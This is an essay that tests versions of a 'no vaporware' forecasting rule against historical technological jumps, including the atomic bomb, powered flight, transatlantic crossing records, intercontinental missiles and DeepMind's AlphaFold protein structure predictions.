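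On 11 September 1933, Rutherford warned a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from splitting atoms were "the merest moonshine", *Nature* reported in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). People often quote this as a blunder, but the physics blog Backreaction defends it in *Advent calendar #23* (2011). Rutherford was discussing beams of protons from a new accelerator. He was right that such a beam uses more energy than the reactions give back, because nuclei and protons are both positively charged and repel each other, so few protons hit their target. The *Nature* report also predicted that the neutron, discovered the year before, would become a powerful research tool.

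Backreaction also describes the historian of science John Jenkin's view that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy but played down the possibility because he feared the weapon that could follow. If Jenkin is right, the leading expert would have deliberately misled an author who consulted him in 1933.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved from Berlin to London, was thinking about Rutherford's remark while walking through the city that autumn. He wrote in his recollections, *England 1933*, that it suddenly occurred to him how a chain reaction might be possible. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could keep itself going. Historians dispute the exact day. The Nuclear Weapon Archive dates the idea to September 1932, but that can't be right if Rutherford's speech prompted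 it.

Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and had it kept secret. The Nuclear Weapon Archive calls this a patent application for the atomic bomb, which overstates what it contained. Szilard did write that a large enough mass could explode, and in an early version he named uranium and thorium as elements that might work. But he had no evidence that any element would behave as he needed. His main example passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium, and it required neutrons bound together in pairs, which nobody had observed. The application is too speculative to satisfy the parts version of the rule, because counting it as a technology in development would mean counting almost any speculative patent.

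The missing discovery came in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons had broken up uranium nuclei. Enrico Fermi had been splitting uranium in Rome since 1934 without realising it. News of fission spread early in 1939. That May, *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939) reported in *Nature* that fission released enough neutrons to make a self-sustaining reaction seem possible, and warned of the danger of an explosion. From then on, an author writing about the chain reaction could cite a journal available in university libraries.

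Experts still had doubts. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about a chain reaction, Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Fermi explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent, and Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote.

In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls showed why the doubts were misplaced. Earlier discussions had mostly considered natural uranium, which is 99.3% uranium-238, an isotope that absorbs too many neutrons. Frisch and Peierls instead considered nearly pure uranium-235 and estimated its critical mass at 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, but they were right that a bomb was feasible. They also estimated that a plant with about 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams a day, enough for a five-kilogram bomb every fifty days.

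Britain began studying the bomb that year, and the American effort became a full construction project in 1942. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, which proved that a controlled chain reaction was possible. The United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945. The public knew nothing of this work, and physicists had largely stopped publishing on fission, partly at Szilard's urging.

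The table applies each version of the rule to these dates, with the years of warning in brackets.

| Version of the rule | Using published evidence | Using secret evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parts, counting only work on a bomb | Missed | 1940 to 1942 (three to five years) |
| Parts, also counting research on chain reactions | 1939 (six years) | 1939 (six years) |
| Method | Missed | Missed |
| Trend | Missed | Missed |

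The method version misses the bomb because people made explosives by chemistry, and no improvement in chemistry leads to fission. The Chicago reactor was a single secret experiment, hardly a method in ordinary use, and even counting it as an existing method would have given less than three years' warning. Under the trend version, explosives as powerful as Fat Man would have been due in about the year 8900.

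The parts version does better, but only if the scenario was written late enough. A ten-year scenario written in 1935 would have missed the bomb under any interpretation of the rule. In 1939, an author who followed the scientific journals and interpreted "in development" broadly could have included it.

### A novelist's atomic bombs

H.G. Wells described atomic bombs long before a rule of using only existing technology would have allowed it. Wells (1914), in *The World Set Free*, imagined a war in which aeroplanes drop them on the capitals of Europe. He took the idea that atoms store energy from the chemist Frederick Soddy and invented a way to release it. The novel is dedicated to Soddy's 1909 book *The Interpretation of Radium*, and a review reprinted as Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) noted the book's influence.

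He even underestimated the energy in uranium. A professor in the novel holds up a bottle containing fourteen ounces of uranium and says it has as much energy as 160 tons of coal. By the figures in Grace's comparison, splitting all of that uranium would release as much energy as burning about 1,300 tonnes of coal.

Wells's fictional chemist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, the year of Szilard's idea, but atomic engines don't arrive until 1953 and the war breaks out in 1956. The bombs are also very different from the real ones. They contain an invented element called Carolinum, lose half their power every seventeen days, and go on erupting like small volcanoes for weeks or even years. An airman sets one off by biting a stud, then heaves it over the side by hand. Wells's atomic engines also drive ordinary cars and produce so much gold as waste that its price collapses. A reader in 1914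 had no way of knowing to prepare for the bombs but not for the glut of gold.

Wells was modest about his predictions in a preface he added to the novel in 1921. He called himself "rather a slow prophet" because war aeroplanes had arrived about twenty years earlier than he had predicted in a previous book, and he said the novel's misses "far outnumber the hits". He thought atomic energy might not arrive until 2056.

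The novel may also have helped bring about what it predicted. It was one of the last books Szilard read before leaving Berlin, although he recalled that he hadn't seen it as a prophecy that might come true.

We can't tell whether Wells had a method or got lucky without knowing how many similar predictions failed. Nobody seems to have counted the ones that relied on technology that didn't yet exist. The closest study is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which checked predictions Americans made about technology in that period. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and experts did no better in their own specialities than other people. *Technological predictions* (Wang) collects examples from 1903 to 1970, including one from a scientist who wanted to make butter from petroleum.

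Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. This counts against the idea that cautious forecasts are automatically safer. The finding doesn't directly test the "no vaporware" rule, though, because a prediction of change can involve a device that engineers are already building.

Wells may have done better when he stayed closer to existing technology. His 1901 book *Anticipations* dealt largely with subjects such as motor vehicles, railways and the growth of cities. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired government analyst, judged about 80% of its predictions at least partly right and 60% extremely accurate. Wells claimed a much worse record for *The World Set Free*, but the two are hard to compare, because Crabtree was scoring someone else's book and gave credit for partial success, while Wells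 was making an offhand remark about his own. *Anticipations* also mentioned the aeroplane only in a footnote.

### Whether the cost jumped too

The atomic bomb was a huge advance in explosive power for its weight, but it doesn't seem to have been one for its price. AI Impacts estimated that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and the same energy from ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, cost about $5,600. An early atomic bomb cost around $335 million to make and had the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, or about $16,800 a ton. Dividing the whole $20 billion cost of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, among the nine bombs built by the end of the first postwar tests gives $111,000 a ton.

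These figures are unreliable. The cost of a nuclear bomb comes from a story in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission whether he knew what his cargo was worth. The conventional prices cover only the explosive, so finished bombs would have cost more. AI Impacts also had no long series of earlier prices, so it couldn't measure a jump in cost and concluded only that one seemed unlikely.

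The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the cost of killing people. He assumed that firebombing cost roughly $10,000 per death in the money of the time, and that an atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. Killing as many people by firebombing as with two atomic bombs would therefore have cost about $2 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project. He estimated that by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred bombs, they were about ten times cheaper than firebombing. On these numbers, nuclear weapons took about four years to build and another four to become clearly cheaper than firebombing. Christiano described the numbers as rough and asked others to correct them.

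Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considered a general reason why costs might not jump. If people start a project as soon as it is barely worth the money, new technologies will rarely be great bargains when they first appear. But this reason doesn't apply to the bomb. Physicists mostly didn't think it was possible until about 1939, so nobody had earlier rejected it as too expensive.

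In the later post on why the bomb was so powerful, Grace suggested that the war might be the explanation. The United States was willing to pay heavily to get the bomb sooner. It enriched uranium by several methods at once, which used about half the project's budget, and other countries later built bombs for much less. If Grace is right, a country at peace might have produced a much cheaper first bomb, and the cost of explosives would also have dropped suddenly. Grace called these guesses speculative.

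Whether the bomb should have surprised a forecaster therefore depends on which measure the forecaster was tracking. The price of explosive power showed no remarkable change in 1945, but explosive power by weight made seven thousand years of progress at once. For people living in a city, the important measure was the number of aircraft needed to destroy it. One atomic bomb replaced 20,000 tons of TNT, which would have taken two thousand bombers carrying ten tons each. Grace usually expects steadier progress in the measures people care about most, but noted that this could be an exception because planes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried.

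The effect on the balance of power is harder to judge. Christiano thought that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive, but several commenters disagreed. The United States had a monopoly for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, and never managed to dictate terms. In 1948 it still had fewer than a hundred bombs, and the slow bombers that carried them were vulnerable to the new jet fighters. One commenter added that a four-year lead in tanks or fighter aircraft would also have decided the Second World War.

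Explosive power jumped further than any other measure and was also the easiest to work out in advance. By early 1939, physicists had estimated that each fission released about 200 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles), while a molecule of TNT releases roughly ten electronvolts. An author could have calculated from this that a working bomb would be vastly more powerful than any chemical explosive, years before anyone could say what it would cost.

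## Flight and missiles: a jump when steady progress crosses a threshold

Unlike the atomic bomb, the aeroplane needed no new physics. Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights on 17 December 1903, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. Aeroplanes then improved fairly steadily, but in 1919 one beat the ocean liners' speed record across the Atlantic, a gain equal to about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. This was a threshold effect, a sudden change in one measure when steady progress on another passes a required level. Here, the crossing speed jumped once aeroplanes had a range of about 1,600 miles.

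### What existed before 1903

In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright (1901) told a meeting of engineers that flight posed three problems: the wings, the engine, and balancing and steering in the air. He thought inventors had already partly solved the first two. Nearly eight years earlier, a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted off the ground, but nobody could balance or steer it.

Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced the talk, said that the lightest steam engines had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier. By 1901, he said, steam engines weighed as little as 10 pounds per horsepower and gas engines 12½ to 15. The Wrights' first design for a powered machine allowed 600 pounds in total, including the pilot and an eight-horsepower engine. At 60 pounds per horsepower, the engine would have weighed 480 pounds, leaving only 120 for the pilot, wings and propellers.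 At 15 pounds per horsepower, it would have weighed 120 pounds and left 480 for the rest. Powered flight therefore required engines below a certain weight per horsepower, and they reached it through ordinary improvement.

Gliders had also shown that wings could carry a person. Otto Lilienthal, a German experimenter, made about two thousand glides, some of more than 1,000 feet, before a crash killed him in 1896. He balanced by shifting his body. The Wrights calculated that he had got only about five hours of practice in the air over five years.

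The brothers mainly added a better way to control the machine and better data. They twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, and later linked this to a movable rudder. Their 1901 glider lifted much less than the published tables of air pressure predicted, so they made their own. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Orville and Wilbur Wright recalled measuring nearly 50 wing shapes at 2½-degree steps from 0 to 45 degrees, about 900 readings in all. They tested the results in nearly a thousand glides in 1902. They also used the tables to design propellers that turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed.

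The parts version of the "no vaporware" rule would have allowed a powered aeroplane from about 1894, nine years before one flew. By then, Hiram Maxim had built the 8,000-pound machine, and other people were working on the problem. The method version would have allowed one at most two or three years before the flight, because the brothers first tried their control system in 1900 and Wilbur described it to the engineers the following year. The trend version gives no date, since before 1903 there was no series of piloted powered flights to extend.

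But an author who used the parts version in 1900 would have found mostly failures. Maxim had given up after spending $100,000, a machine paid for by the French government had not worked, and Lilienthal was dead. The Wrights recalled that the public had come to see people who believed in flight as no different from inventors of perpetual motion machines.

### The sceptics

In September 1901, the month of Wilbur's talk, *McClure's Magazine* published *Is the Airship Coming?* by Simon Newcomb, a prominent American astronomer. Newcomb thought a flying machine able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force". His main argument was that larger machines are harder to keep in the air. Doubling every dimension of a machine increases its weight eightfold (2³) but its wing area only fourfold (2²), so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. He expected a watchmaker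 to build the first successful flying machine, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't rule out an aeroplane large enough for a person. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can stay up by flying √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Lilienthal had already flown on 151 square feet of wing. Newcomb's article doesn't mention gliders or petrol engines. He imagined a metal sheet twenty metres square, light and stiff enough to hold up a man. Its area would have been about fourteen times the wing area of the cloth-covered glider the Wrights flew that summer.

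Newcomb's best-known sentence on flight is in his 1906 essay collection, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He wrote that "no possible combination of known substances, known forms of machinery" and known forces could make a practicable machine in which people would "fly long distances through the air". He considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. The book's preface says he took the essay mainly from the *Independent*, a New York weekly, and partly from *McClure's*. The *Independent* article appeared on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, but it is unclear whether it already contained the sentence. Today in Science History, a website that traces quotations, cites only the book.

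The *Independent* article certainly contained much of the argument. A newspaper summary from the time, *The Prospects for Flying*, repeats the point about size. Fred Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, quotes another passage, in which Newcomb asked how a pilot could land if an aeroplane falls as soon as it slows down. Wilbur had answered this two years earlier, when he told the engineers that he and Orville, lying flat, had landed their glider at more than 20 miles per hour without injuring the pilot or damaging the machine.

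The *New York Times* was even more dismissive. On 7 October 1903, an aeroplane built for the US government by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. According to IFLScience, the newspaper mocked the attempt two days later in an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. It argued that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to evolve easy flight, mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in "from one million to ten million years", provided somebody first overcame the limits on how strong materials could be for their weight. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial, as EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* notes. On 10 December, a week before the flight, the *Times* advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money, according to Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011).

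Not everyone in the press agreed. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine article from the same autumn, mainly expressed regret over the bad publicity and said that no scientist succeeds in every experiment.

Wilbur Wright is the most interesting sceptic because he knew the existing technology so well. In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, he admitted telling Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years", according to Great Aviation Quotes, an online collection. He was recalling a private remark seven years later, and the details are uncertain. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports his prediction as "not within our lifetime", while Orville remembered "a thousand years". All the versions refer to the end of the 1901 season, when the glider had produced far less lift than the brothers expected. But within weeks, Wilbur told the engineers that balance and steering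 were the only remaining obstacles.

Newcomb erred more by ignoring existing technology than by relying on it too much. He asked whether known materials and forces were enough, which is close to the test in the "no vaporware" rule, but he overlooked gliders and light petrol engines. He also argued that when earlier generations had failed at a problem, people almost never solved it without discovering something entirely new. This can be a sensible way to forecast, but here the missing discovery, the light engine, had mostly arrived. Wilbur, by contrast, knew what the parts could do but still misjudged the date by decades, because he had just learned that the standard data were wrong and couldn't tell how long it would take to replace them.

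People can also fail to learn that a machine exists. In 1904 and 1905, the Wright brothers flew over a cow pasture next to a public road and an electric railway, after inviting the Dayton newspapers to watch. Passengers on the railway who saw them kept asking the *Daily News* why it printed nothing. The paper's former city editor told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it." Anyone who relied on newspapers to list existing technologies could have left out the aeroplane nearly two years after it first flew.

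### The Atlantic crossing of 1919

Ocean liners had been gradually getting faster since about 1840. *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, reports that the first regular steamships took more than ten days to cross the Atlantic, and that this had fallen to about six by the 1870s. In 1909, the fastest liner averaged around 26 knots, or 30 miles per hour.

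In June 1919, the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified Vickers Vimy bomber. They were competing for a prize that the *Daily Mail* had proposed in 1913, before the war put the contest on hold, according to Skift's *The Battle for the Future of Airlines Is Still Being Fought* (2017). The flight took about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) puts its average speed at 106 knots, which was 351 years ahead of the trend. The record had risen by 80 knots in ten years, which the earlier trend would have taken 361 years to match, so the past rate must have been a little over 0.2 knots a year. The ocean liner records are probably among the more reliable figures in the AI Impacts data, because shipping companies competed for the record and broke it often.

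Grace used the Wright Flyer to show that aeroplanes had not suddenly become fast. The Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles per hour, which liners didn't average until 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a substantial jump. Even this overstates its lead, because it compares a brief top speed with an average over thousands of miles. But the Flyer couldn't cross the Atlantic, so its speed had no effect on the record for crossings. By the time an aeroplane could fly that far, sixteen years of improvement had raised aeroplane speeds to about 122 miles per hour, and all of this gain appeared in the record at once.

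Falling just short of the threshold gave aircraft no speed advantage over ships. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, another crew crossed the ocean by air in several stages. They covered more than half the distance in a single flight of about 15 hours, but the whole trip took more than ten days, longer than a fast ship took.

A jump of this kind can be large because the new technology is very fast or because the old one has almost stopped improving, and both were true in 1919.

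The official airspeed record doesn't require a flight as long as an ocean crossing, and it rose much more smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump by the Fairey Delta 2. That aircraft reached 1,132 miles per hour on 10 March 1956, over 300 miles per hour faster than the previous year's record, according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*. The crossing record didn't reach a similar speed until 1973, when the supersonic airliner Concorde averaged 1,035 knots, or about 1,190 miles per hour.

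Concorde therefore repeated the pattern of 1919, in which aircraft reached a high speed years before they had the range to cross an ocean at that speed. But AI Impacts measured Concorde's jump at only 19 years of progress, because the previous record belonged to other aircraft and had been rising much faster than the liners' record ever did.

### A missile that had to be fast

In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that it flew at about 10,000 knots, a jump in speed equal to about 500 years of progress. By Grace's rough calculation, the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from around 14 hours to 24 minutes.

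An aeroplane can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel, but a ballistic missile has to be fast. Its engines burn for only a short time and then it coasts, so its range depends on its speed when they stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest range is R = v²/g, reached when the missile climbs at 45 degrees, where v is that speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

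The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 1,600 miles, or 2,575 kilometres. The formula gives v = √(9.8 × 2,575,000), or about 5,000 metres per second. At 45 degrees, the horizontal part is about 3,550 metres per second, or roughly 7,000 knots, which matches Grace's figure. A missile that jumped ahead by less than a hundred years of progress would have travelled horizontally at less than 2,314 knots, and AI Impacts calculated that it would have come down within 300 kilometres. So any ballistic missile that crossed the Atlantic in the 1950s had to beat the speed record by centuries of progress.

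Grace argued that someone watching rockets could have predicted this jump, because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and the range they needed required a speed far above the record. A large jump was not inevitable, since aeroplanes might have reached similar speeds first.

The German V-2 rocket shows how early the prediction was possible. AI Impacts lists it as reaching an altitude of 174.6 kilometres in 1944. In the simple formula, a rocket's greatest range is twice the greatest height it can reach, so this figure implies a range of about 350 kilometres and a horizontal speed of about 2,500 knots. That is almost nine times the 288 knots averaged by the Lockheed Constellation, which broke the Atlantic record in 1945, but the V-2 could not fly far enough to cross. A rocket needed about 7.4 times the V-2's range to do so, and since range rises with the square of speed, it had to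 go about √7.4, or 2.7, times as fast.

A forecaster in 1945 could therefore have worked out the minimum size of the jump, but its date would have been much harder to predict. If rocket altitudes had kept growing by the same percentage each year as between 1942 and 1944, rockets could have crossed the ocean by about 1950. If they had gained the same number of kilometres each year, it would have taken until about 1969. The true date fell between these estimates, but nineteen years is a long gap for military planning, and two data points are far too few to choose a curve.

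The method version of the rule would have allowed scenarios to include an intercontinental missile from 1944, thirteen years before the missile arrived, because it only required a larger rocket of the same general kind. The parts version would have allowed it just as early if the V-2 counts as an early example. Otherwise, an author would have had to wait until a project to build an intercontinental missile existed, and the governments running such projects had good reason to hide them.

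### Which trends a forecaster has to watch

The trend version fails in both cases if an author only extrapolates the past record. They could not have predicted the 1919 crossing from liner speeds up to 1909, or the R-7 from the speeds of transatlantic aircraft. To foresee a threshold effect, a forecaster has to look at a technology that isn't competing yet. They need to know what it must achieve to compete, how quickly it is approaching that level, and how well it would perform if it could compete today. The entry requirement may be easy to find, as with the width of an ocean or the pass mark of a test for AI systems.

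The early history of the aeroplane shows how hard it is to predict when something will happen, even when the requirement is clear. The Wrights' longest flight grew from 852 feet in December 1903 to 24 miles in October 1905, doubling about every three months. At that pace, an aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic in the spring of 1907. If flights had instead gained the same number of miles each year, they would have reached the 1,600 miles needed for the crossing in the 2020s. By 1913, a forecaster had better evidence, including a prize offered by a newspaper that thought the crossing was close. The parts version would have allowed the crossing from 1913 at the latest, six years before it happened.

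The approach can also fail because people watch the wrong requirement. Chanute said that engineers who looked into flight had quickly decided that engine weight was the great obstacle. Anyone who tracked only engine weight would have expected aeroplanes in the mid-1890s, when Maxim's machine lifted off the ground. The remaining obstacle was control, which nobody had quantified. The best available measure was perhaps pilots' hours of practice in the air, and Lilienthal's five hours would probably not have looked like the start of a trend.

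Finally, a technology may have no weaker version to watch. Aeroplanes and rockets improved over short distances for years before they could cross an ocean, and anyone who thought to compare aeroplanes with ships, or rockets with aircraft, could see how fast they already were. The atomic bomb also depended on a threshold, its critical mass, but no smaller fission bombs came before it.

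## Protein structure prediction: a jump from recombined methods

Forecasters of flight and the atomic bomb had few measurements to work with, but in protein structure prediction, independent judges had scored the best methods every two years since 1994. In 2018 a specialist extrapolated from those scores and estimated that researchers might solve the main problem in about four years. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, solved it in two, mostly by recombining existing techniques.

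### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists want to know the shape because it largely determines what the protein does and which drugs will bind to it. They can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment, for example by crystallising the protein and studying how it scatters X-rays, is slow and sometimes fails. Researchers have therefore tried for half a century to calculate the shape from that order.

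The contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), uses proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve, but have not made public. Competitors usually get three weeks to predict a structure from a protein's sequence, and automatic servers get 72 hours. The judges don't know whose predictions they are marking, according to the organisers' report on the 2018 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019).

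The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A judge lays the predicted structure over the real one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. The score is the average of these four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of a small atom. Random predictions score between 20 and 30, a score above about 50 usually means that the overall fold is right, and a score above about 75 means that many atomic details are right too. Nobody expects 100 because experiments also have errors, and the organisers treat anything above 90 as competitive with an experiment.

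### From stagnation to AlphaFold

When a protein resembles one whose structure is already known, a program can use the known structure as a template. The hardest targets have no such template. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who entered his own program in 2018, reported in a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), that scores on these targets had been basically flat for about ten years before 2012.

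An old idea ended the stagnation. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. By comparing the same protein in many species, researchers can look for pairs that change together and infer which ones touch. The proposal dates from 1994, but from 2000 to 2014 only about 20% of the most confident predictions were correct, even though sequence data grew enormously. One difficulty was indirect links. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they are far apart.

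New statistical methods dealt with this by considering all the pairs at once, and by 2016 the best group was getting 47% right. In 2018 several groups reached about 70% with deep neural networks, which treated the table of contacts much like an image.

DeepMind's first program, AlphaFold, won that year. It estimated how likely two amino acids were to be at each of a range of distances, rather than predicting only whether they touched. It then adjusted the whole structure until the distances fitted these estimates as well as possible. Jinbo Xu, an academic competitor, had published a similar way of predicting distances a few weeks before the results came out, although his program kept only the most likely distance for each pair. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas like these and half from very good engineering.

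AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold raised the best score on hard targets by about 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. The runner-up made almost exactly one average round's progress. By AI Impacts' measure, AlphaFold's gain was 3.6 years of progress in two years, a jump of only 1.6 years. AlQuraishi thought academics might have made the same gain by 2020 by combining their separate improvements.

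### The extrapolation and the result

AlQuraishi wrote that if AlphaFold's pace continued, the mean score might reach about 85 after two more rounds, or four years. The problem might then count as solved, at least for a protein's overall shape.

He had several reasons for doubting that it would continue. He thought it would take new conceptual breakthroughs. DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event, so the boost from its engineering might not recur. The problem was also much further from solved on a stricter score that gives more weight to fine detail. Finally, he wrote that new protein structures were not appearing at an increasing rate, so programs could not rely on a growing supply of training data. This last objection looks weak, unless he meant only truly novel kinds of structure. An essay on the forecasting site Metaculus reports that researchers added 2,938 structures to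 the main public database in 2000 and 15,436 in 2020.

AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in the 2020 contest. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) plotted the best prediction for each target in that round against the target's difficulty. The trend line fell from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest, while in 2018 it had been a little above 60 for the hardest. The best predictions scored above 90 for about two thirds of the 96 targets, and AlphaFold 2 made nearly all the best predictions. The organisers found that the 2020 proteins were harder than those of the previous few rounds, so an easier test does not explain the higher scores.

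AlQuraishi had been extrapolating scores on hard targets, so his forecast should be compared with the 85 at the hard end of the line, which is the score he had forecast for 2022. The match is partly luck, because his figure was one group's average and the organisers' line used the best prediction from any group, but it makes the size of the jump easy to estimate. Progress that was forecast to take four years took two, which is a two-year jump. At the slower pace from before AlphaFold, the same progress would have taken about 4 × 1.8 = 7.2 years, which makes the jump about five years. Scores were flat in the decade before 2012, so the jump is infinite when measured against that pace.

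None of these trends was long or steady enough to make the jump a robust discontinuity. The score's ceiling also limits how large any jump can look. From 60, a program could gain at most about 35 points before reaching the 95 that AlphaFold 2 got on easy targets. Even at the slower pace of about 3.5 points a year, those 35 points would have taken ten years, so a program that gained them all in one round would have been only about eight years ahead. No program could therefore have passed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on this measure.

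### What was new in AlphaFold 2

DeepMind described the program only vaguely at the 2020 conference. The full method appeared the following July, in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, by Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021). Most of the main ingredients were around in 2018:

- **Data.** Public databases already held known structures and the sequences of related proteins. Programs had used both for years, and using known structures as templates was one of the oldest tricks in the field.
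- **Attention.** This is a technique that lets a neural network learn which parts of its input matter most to each other. Google researchers had built the transformer, the design behind modern language models, around it in 2017.
- **End-to-end training.** The first AlphaFold predicted distances and passed them to a separate procedure that built the structure. In an end-to-end program, errors in the final structure can correct every earlier step. AlQuraishi and a group led by John Ingraham had each developed such a program by 2018, but neither could compete with the leaders, partly because they used much less evolutionary information.

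The new part was how DeepMind combined these methods. Earlier programs reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of amino acids, then fed those statistics to a network. AlphaFold 2 worked on the sequences themselves and, as its representation of the protein improved, kept revising which ones it used. AlQuraishi, in his second post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), called this approach novel but noted simpler precedents. DeepMind also built some facts about protein geometry into the network, had it produce three-dimensional coordinates directly, and made it estimate its error at each point in the chain.

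Computing power doesn't seem to explain why DeepMind succeeded first. Training took about 128 of Google's specialised chips for several weeks, which is a lot for a university group but unremarkable for a large company. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought the other competitors together probably had far more people and computers than DeepMind, but spread across many small rival teams. A 2018 inventory of techniques would have included nearly everything AlphaFold 2 needed, but it wouldn't have shown that anyone would combine them so quickly.

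### How each version of the rule would have judged it

Suppose an author in late 2018 had written a scenario in which a program matches laboratory experiments on most single proteins by 2020. The parts version would have easily allowed it, since the ingredients existed and DeepMind was working on the problem. But it would also have allowed the same scenario in 1994, when the first contest brought together people who were already writing structure prediction programs. The parts version can be used to check whether a kind of device exists, but not how good it will be. By 2020, structure prediction programs had existed for at least 26 years, and what was new was their accuracy.

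Whether the method version misses the jump depends on what counts as the method. If it means training neural networks on known proteins, this version would have allowed the scenario from 2016 onward, when Xu published what AlQuraishi considered the first real success of deep learning in the field. If it means the specific design of the first AlphaFold, which won in 2018, this version probably misses AlphaFold 2. Other groups spent the next two years improving that design and surpassed the first AlphaFold, but they stayed far behind the second.

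Many experts in 2018 would also have said that no method of this kind was enough. Since 2008, the contest had included a separate category for refining rough structures, because its organisers believed atomic accuracy would require simulating physical forces. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded in 2021 that this assumption seemed wrong. AlQuraishi had also thought such accuracy might be impossible without physics-based methods. A scenario author who asked the experts could have left the result out, even though the rule of using only existing technology allowed it.

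Extrapolating the trend would have put the result in 2022. On a straight line from 60 to 85, hard targets would have scored about 72 in 2020, good enough to get a protein's overall shape right but well short of experimental accuracy.

| Version of the rule | First year it allows the result | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Parts, counting any program for the task | 1994 | 26 years |
| Parts, counting AlphaFold 2's main ingredients | 2018 | Two years |
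| Method, meaning neural networks trained on proteins | 2016 | Four years |
| Method, meaning the winning design of 2018 | Missed | None |
| Trend, at AlphaFold's pace | 2018, but dated 2022 | Two years, if an error of two years is acceptable |
| Trend, at the pace before AlphaFold | Dated about 2025 | None |

### What forecasters expected

Metaculus combines probability estimates from its users. From early 2019, its forecasters gave a chance of more than 80% to a breakthrough in protein structure prediction by 2031, under strict criteria that AlphaFold 2 did not technically meet. They therefore expected a breakthrough, but its date probably surprised them. If the chance was 80% over twelve years and the same in every year, the chance of a breakthrough in the first two years was 1 − 0.2^(1/6), or about 24%.

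They did worse on the next round. In December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether an Alphabet company would come first in the main category of the 2022 contest. Its 127 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but DeepMind didn't enter, and the answer was no. The Metaculus essay had put the chance at only 40%, mainly because its author thought there was an even chance that Alphabet would stay away. The forecasters were in a sense right about the technology, since the top five servers for single proteins all used modified versions of AlphaFold 2, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*.

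### A missed jump or a two-year error

After the 2020 results, people on Twitter quoted AlQuraishi's old post as a successful prediction. He replied that it was not. He had expected programs to get the overall shape right by 2022, but not to score above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s. He had also expected a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, roughly the second-best group's error in 2020. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he still guessed a median score of only about 80.

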